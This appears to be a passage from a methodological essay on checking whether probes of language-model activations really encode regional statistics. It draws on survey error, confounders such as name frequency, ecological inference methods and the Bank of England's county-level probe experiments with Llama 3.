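Current data still have this problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Data Show Large Gains in Educational Attainment* (2026) describes the latest five-year estimates, which cover 2020 to 2024. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* notes that margins of error are even wider in files that include 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the survey.

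Merging tracts reduces the error, but Spielman and Folch warn that combining a rich tract with a poor one creates a middle-income area that did not exist. Their algorithm therefore merges similar neighbouring tracts, and only as many as needed to reach a chosen precision. This suits mapmaking, but it could inflate a probe's correlation if the researcher groups tracts by the statistic the probe predicts, as Blalock did in his grouping experiments.

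The ceiling assumes that the probe's predictions are unrelated to the survey's errors. A language model might have memorised the published estimates, errors included, and a probe could then exceed the ceiling. Buckmann and colleagues found that a model's text output matched the recorded population of many counties exactly. A researcher can check for memorised errors by scoring the probe against an independent survey of the same areas. If the score falls by more than the second survey's noise explains, the probe may be reproducing the first survey's errors.

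### Testing a rival variable at the same unit

Sometimes the simple clue is a single variable that differs between regions. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) found such a variable behind an apparent measure of racial bias. The measure was the word embedding association test, which compares how close two groups of names lie to pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means that Black names lie closer to unpleasant words, relative to white names. As with a probe, the evidence is a correlation between a number computed from embeddings and a fact about the world, but the test is not a probe because nobody trains it to predict an outcome.

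The study covered 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Van Loon and colleagues trained one set of word vectors on a sample from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the association test on each area's vectors, repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results. The table gives standardised regression coefficients between the test scores and five measures of racial animus. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

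| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Frequency of Black names | Percentage Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 | 0.12* |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 | 0.16* |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

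All five associations remained significant with the standard controls, which included poverty, education, population density and census division. None remained significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often distinctively Black names appeared in each area's tweets, as a share of all appearances of the test's names. Word embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words and common words near positive ones. Black names are rare on Twitter where few Black people live, so the test gives higher bias scores there regardless of what people think. The negative associations were already a reason for suspicion, since areas with more racial resentment had lower bias scores.

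van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains every one of the associations. The evidence is strong for implicit bias, whose coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 with either the standard controls or name frequency, and only its significance changed. With 214 areas, even a simple correlation near zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.13, so the study cannot rule out small remaining associations.

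The rival variable, name frequency, worked as a test because van Loon and colleagues measured it in the same tweets and for the same metropolitan areas as the bias score. The nine census divisions were too coarse because they cannot account for differences between areas in the same division. The percentage of Black residents was available for each area, but it is only a rough substitute for name frequency, and two associations remained after controlling for it.

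A researcher can test a probe in the same way. Suppose a probe's predicted county incomes correlate at 0.60 with true incomes. A rival explanation is that the activations mostly reflect how often each county appears in text. The researcher counts the mentions of each county and finds that the counts correlate at 0.70 with true incomes and 0.80 with the predictions. The standardised coefficient for the predictions, after controlling for mentions, is

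(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.04/0.36 = 0.11

The number of times a county is mentioned accounts for 49.0% of the variance in true incomes on its own, and adding the probe's predictions raises this to only 49.4%. The probe's correlation of 0.60 is real, but it provides almost no evidence that the model encodes information about income beyond how often people write about a county.

If the researcher then averages the counties into states, they must average the mention counts with the same grouping and weights as the incomes and predictions. All three correlations can change, so a rival explanation may account for the county result but not the state result, or the reverse.

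## Drawing fine-scale conclusions when only aggregate data exist

All the checks so far require true values for the units a claim is about, and sometimes nobody has published them. A statistics office may release figures for states but not for counties. An election office may report a candidate's votes in each precinct but not how Black and white residents voted. Social scientists call the attempt to recover this detail from aggregate data "ecological inference", and they have worked on it since Robinson showed that correlations across areas cannot be used as substitutes for correlations across individuals. A researcher who trains a probe on state values and then makes a claim about counties has the same problem.

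### What the totals alone establish

Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, 400 in group A and 600 in group B, and 700 have some trait. Even if everyone in B has the trait, the other 100 people with it must belong to A, so at least 25% of A has it. But all 400 members of A could have it, along with 300 members of B. The share of A with the trait is therefore between 25% and 100%.

In general, if A makes up a share X of an area and a share T of all residents have the trait, then A's rate lies between

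max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X) and min(1, T / X)

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the sociologists Duncan and Davis used a numerical example in 1953 to show that aggregate data restrict the possible fine-scale answers without determining which is correct. The limits on those answers are called the Duncan–Davis bounds. A formal theory of such bounds followed only in the 1990s.

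The bounds need no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful. Here they don't establish which group has the trait more often, because the rates could be 25% for A and 100% for B, or 100% for A and 50% for B. A group's bounds are narrow when almost everyone belongs to it. If A made up 90% of the district, its rate would have to be between 67% and 78%.

Totals for smaller areas can also narrow them. Suppose the election office publishes separate figures for the two halves of the district.

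| | Members of A | Members of B | Residents with the trait | Members of A with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 350 | 150 | 450 | 300 to 350 |
| Second half | 50 | 450 | 250 | 0 to 50 |
| Whole district | 400 | 600 | 700 | 300 to 400 |

At least 300 of the 400 members of A must now have the trait, so A's lower bound rises from 25% to 75%. B's rate is between 50% and 67%, so the trait must be more common in A. The finer totals are enough to show this because the two groups live mostly in different halves.

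### Goodman's regression

Goodman's regression, also published in 1953, replaces the range with a single estimate by comparing areas. If *a* and *b* are the rates in the two groups, every area satisfies

T = X·a + (1 − X)·b

A researcher plots T against X for many areas and fits a straight line. The line's height at X = 1, which represents an imaginary area where everyone belongs to A, estimates *a*, and its height at X = 0 estimates *b*.

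For the two halves of the district, the line runs through T = 0.5 at X = 0.1 and T = 0.9 at X = 0.7. At X = 1 it reaches 1.10, so the method estimates that 110% of A has the trait. The method fails because it assumes that a group's rate doesn't depend on how large the group is locally. No single pair of possible rates fits both halves, so at least one group's rate must differ between the halves.

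*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if the rates were exactly the same everywhere, every area would lie on the line and R² would be 1. In real data the rates vary and the areas scatter around the line, but the estimate is still right on average if that variation is unrelated to the groups' shares and to the size of the area.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) illustrates what happens when the assumption is false. George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 on a segregationist platform, did better in North Carolina counties with more Black residents because white support for him was higher there. A naive reading of the regression slope would suggest that Black voters favoured him, but in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him.

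Goodman's regression can give the wrong group rates even when the scatterplot is a straight line. Suppose the overall rate in every area is T = 0.4 + 0.2X, where X is group A's share of the area. The regression gives rates of 60% for A and 40% for B. But the same totals would result if A and B had identical rates within each area, and both rates rose from 40% to 60% as A's share grew. In an area that is half A, both explanations give an overall rate of 50%, but the first gives 60% for A and 40% for B, while the second gives 50% for both groups.

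Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* that if each group's rate can change in a straight line with X, the model has four unknown numbers, but the relationship between T and X determines only three. Data from more areas of the same kind don't determine the fourth, so the researchers used the Duncan–Davis bounds to limit its range. In the datasets that met their selection rules, out of 459 with known answers, this narrowed the bounds by about 45% on average, and the new range still contained the truth more than 97% of the time. The narrower range depends on the straight-line assumption, which the original bounds do not need.

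### King's method

*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) combines the bounds and the regression into one method. For the district above, the totals require that 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.7, which is a line on a graph of *a* against *b*. The district's true pair of rates must lie somewhere on this line, and every other area has its own line.

King assumes that the pairs of rates come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. The method estimates this distribution from all the lines together, then finds the most plausible stretch of each area's line. It therefore gives an overall estimate and one for each area, none of which can be impossible.

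This doesn't remove Goodman's problem. King's basic model uses the same distribution for areas of every composition, so it also relies on the assumption that a group's rate is unrelated to its local share. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which this assumption held. The true rate for one group was 0.508; Goodman's regression gave 0.509 and King's method gave 0.511. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of residents and all its members had the trait. The true rate rose only to 0.53, but the regression overestimated it by more than 40 percentage points, and King's method was not much more accurate.

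King writes that the method "works in practice" but accepts that no method can be accurate in every instance. The book includes diagnostics and extensions for cases where the basic assumption fails. Using them well requires some knowledge of how the rates vary, and the totals provide only part of that knowledge.

### Testing the methods against known answers

Kuriwaki and McCartan compared these methods using North Carolina's public voter file, which lists the race, party registration and precinct of about 5.1 million people. They added up the records to get totals for 2,465 precincts, estimated party registration by race from the totals alone, and checked the estimates against the individual records.

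The table gives the percentage of each group registered as Democrats. The count model is a widely used method, related to King's, that handles several parties at once. The last method is Kuriwaki and McCartan's own regression, which adjusts for education, income, age, population density and distance to a large city or university.

| | Truth | Goodman | King | Count model | Regression with adjustments |
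|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Black | 73.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| Hispanic | 33.2 | 8.1 | 85.9 | 12.3 | 28.7 |
| Gap between Black and white | 54.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 66.6 |

Every method exaggerated the gap between Black and white voters, by 11 to 18 points. As with Goodman's regression, this happened because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the regression line. American courts use such estimates to decide whether voting is racially polarised.

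The estimates for Hispanic voters are worse because no precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so the methods had to extrapolate from 27% to 100%. Goodman's regression and King's method erred in opposite directions. King's estimate was 53 points too high, but its standard error was 1.1 points. The adjustments improved these estimates a great deal but hardly improved those for Black voters.

The second test used anonymous ballot records from the 2020 election in 63 congressional districts to estimate how many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. The methods tended to underestimate this ticket splitting. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican House candidate, but the regression estimated 9%. It also estimated that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose the Republican. Ticket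 splitting was rarest in the most one-sided precincts, which again had the most influence. Adjusting for other variables improved the estimates only modestly.

Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend treating ecological inference like any other attempt to learn from observational data:

- Adjust for area-level variables that may be related to both a group's share and its rate. The regression should multiply each variable by each group's share, so that the groups' rates can change with it.
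- Check that the groups' shares still vary after the adjustment. For the Wallace vote, the share of a county's population enslaved in 1860 would be a sensible adjustment, but it predicts the Black share so closely that little variation remains.
- Look for areas with an unusual composition that have a large influence on the line, and compare the estimates with the Duncan–Davis bounds.
- Calculate how strong an unmeasured variable would have to be to overturn the result, using the measured ones as a guide.

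The last check shows that, in an analysis of the Wallace vote across eleven southern states, leaving out the variable for state could have shifted the estimate by nearly 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. An unmeasured variable of similar strength could easily overturn that result. In the North Carolina example, leaving out any one variable added less than 10 points of bias, so the conclusion that Black and white voters register differently is safe, even though the estimated gap is too large.

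Kuriwaki and McCartan call the central assumption untestable in practice, but an earlier paper, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025), proposes a statistical test of it. Such a test can expose some violations, but passing it is weaker evidence that the assumption holds. In the straight-line example above, the two explanations predict the same average relationship between T and X, so no test of that relationship could tell them apart.

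### From voters to counties

A state's unemployment rate is the average of its counties' rates, weighted by the size of their labour forces. For Texas, that is one equation with 254 unknowns. The Duncan–Davis bounds apply here, with a county in place of group A. If a state has 5% unemployment, a county with half the state's labour force must have a rate between 0% and 10%. For a county with 5% of the labour force or less, the bounds are 0% and 100%, and the average Texas county has only 0.4% of the state's labour force.

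A probe that fits the state values perfectly can therefore be right or wrong about the counties. Suppose two states have unemployment rates of 4% and 6%, and each has two counties of equal size. A probe trained on state values predicts 3% and 5% for the first state's counties and 5% and 7% for the second's. The table compares these predictions with three possible sets of true county rates.

| | First state | Second state | r across states | r across counties |
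|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates, case 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True rates, case 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| True rates, case 3 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The state values are the same in all three cases, so they cannot show which one is true. In case 3 the probe orders the counties of both states backwards.

Goodman's regression can't be applied directly here, because it requires many areas that contain the same two groups in different proportions, and a county belongs to only one state. A claim about counties needs a different assumption. If a certain change in the activations goes with one more point of unemployment between states, the same change must also go with one more point between counties within a state. Like Goodman's assumption, this one can be false even if the state-level fit shows no problem. The alternative is to obtain true values for at least some counties.

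### The Bank of England's county probes

Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England tested this assumption on data where the county values are known. They also trained probes on the county values.

They filled in prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" with each place and statistic, and trained ridge probes on the last token's activations at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They withheld whole states for validation. The table compares the probe's predictions with the numbers the model wrote when it completed the sentences, using each one's rank correlation with the true values, averaged over 25 repeats.

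| County statistic | Probe | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Life expectancy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rent for two bedrooms | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Personal income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GDP per person | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Population change | 0.51 | 0.41 |

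Buckmann and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern for 374 British districts, 401 German districts and 244 European Union regions, in tests that withheld larger regions or whole countries. The probes did very well on some statistics, such as British house prices (0.94), and almost failed on others, such as investment per employee in Germany (0.12). The European scores were sometimes unstable. For unemployment, the probes' correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across repeats, while the written answers reached 0.88.

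These correlations pool counties from different states, but Buckmann and colleagues also calculated correlations within each state that had at least 50 counties. The probe beat the written answers in most of these states on every statistic tested except population. Mortgage data covered too few counties to test. This is evidence that the activations contain information about differences within states, but the written answers are a low standard for most statistics because they clustered on a few distinct values, which limits how well they can rank counties.

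### Training on states and predicting counties

In the test most relevant to missing county data, Buckmann and colleagues trained the probe only on values for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., then applied it to the activations for 3,142 counties, using the same prompt. They call this super-resolution, after the image-sharpening technique. They compared the predictions with the model's written answers and with a baseline that assigns each state's value to all its counties.

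The probe beat the written answers on most statistics, although it had only 51 training examples and 4,096 activations per example. In the United States, copying the state value did worse than both. In Germany, where the probe learned from 38 regions and predicted 401 districts, copying the regional value worked well for many statistics, so a good score is weaker evidence that the model encodes differences between districts in the same region.

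Population was the clear failure, with predictions worse than random. A probe trained on county values reached 0.87 with the same model, so the activations were not the cause. The larger size of states could make all the predictions too high, but that alone would not change their order. The probe must therefore have learned something from the states that put the counties in the wrong order. One possible reason is that population adds up across counties, whereas most of the other statistics are rates or averages. A probe that relied on the state in a county's name might predict high populations for all 254 counties in Texas, many of which have few residents.

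Copying assigns the same value to every county in a state, so it gives no information about their order. A probe that does better than copying on the other statistics has probably captured some of the differences between counties within a state, even though it was trained without county values. A correlation across states cannot support that conclusion. In the example with two states, the probe's better result would be evidence against case 3.

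"Probably" is necessary because the copied value is a weaker comparison than the group-mean oracle described earlier. Suppose one urban county has 80% of a state's people and an average income of $60,000, while nine rural counties share the rest and average $30,000 each. The state's average is $54,000, but the plain average of its ten counties is $33,000. Predicting $33,000 for every county would be much closer for most of them than copying $54,000, although neither prediction ranks the counties. Measuring the state-trained probe's correlation within states would remove this uncertainty.

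It is also uncertain how far the result extends to statistics that nobody has published for counties. Buckmann and colleagues deliberately chose figures from before the models' training data ended, so Llama 3's training data may have included many of the county values. This makes the test easier than estimating unpublished statistics, where the method would be most useful, though it doesn't undermine the claim that the model's activations contain county-level information.

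Their other experiments are further reason for caution about applying a probe trained in one setting to another. In tests such as training probes on British and European unemployment and then predicting American unemployment, the probes did worse on average than the written answers, sometimes by a large margin. Probes trained on all but one of the statistics in a dataset also usually predicted the remaining one less well than the written answers did.

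A modest number of county values can replace much of this guesswork. Probes trained on only 25 labelled examples beat the written answers on most statistics, by 5 points of rank correlation on average. A researcher could instead use the labels to check a probe trained on state values. If its predictions correlate at 0.60 with the true values of 50 independently chosen counties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. To check how well the probe ranks counties within states, the sample should include several counties from each of several states.

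When no county values exist, the model's own written answers can serve as rough labels. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on these answers together with true values for other statistics. The network almost always beat the written answers, by 7.2 points on average. This method works only if the written answers rank the counties roughly correctly. For businesses per 100,000 people, the answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the true values, and a researcher without county data could not have detected the problem.
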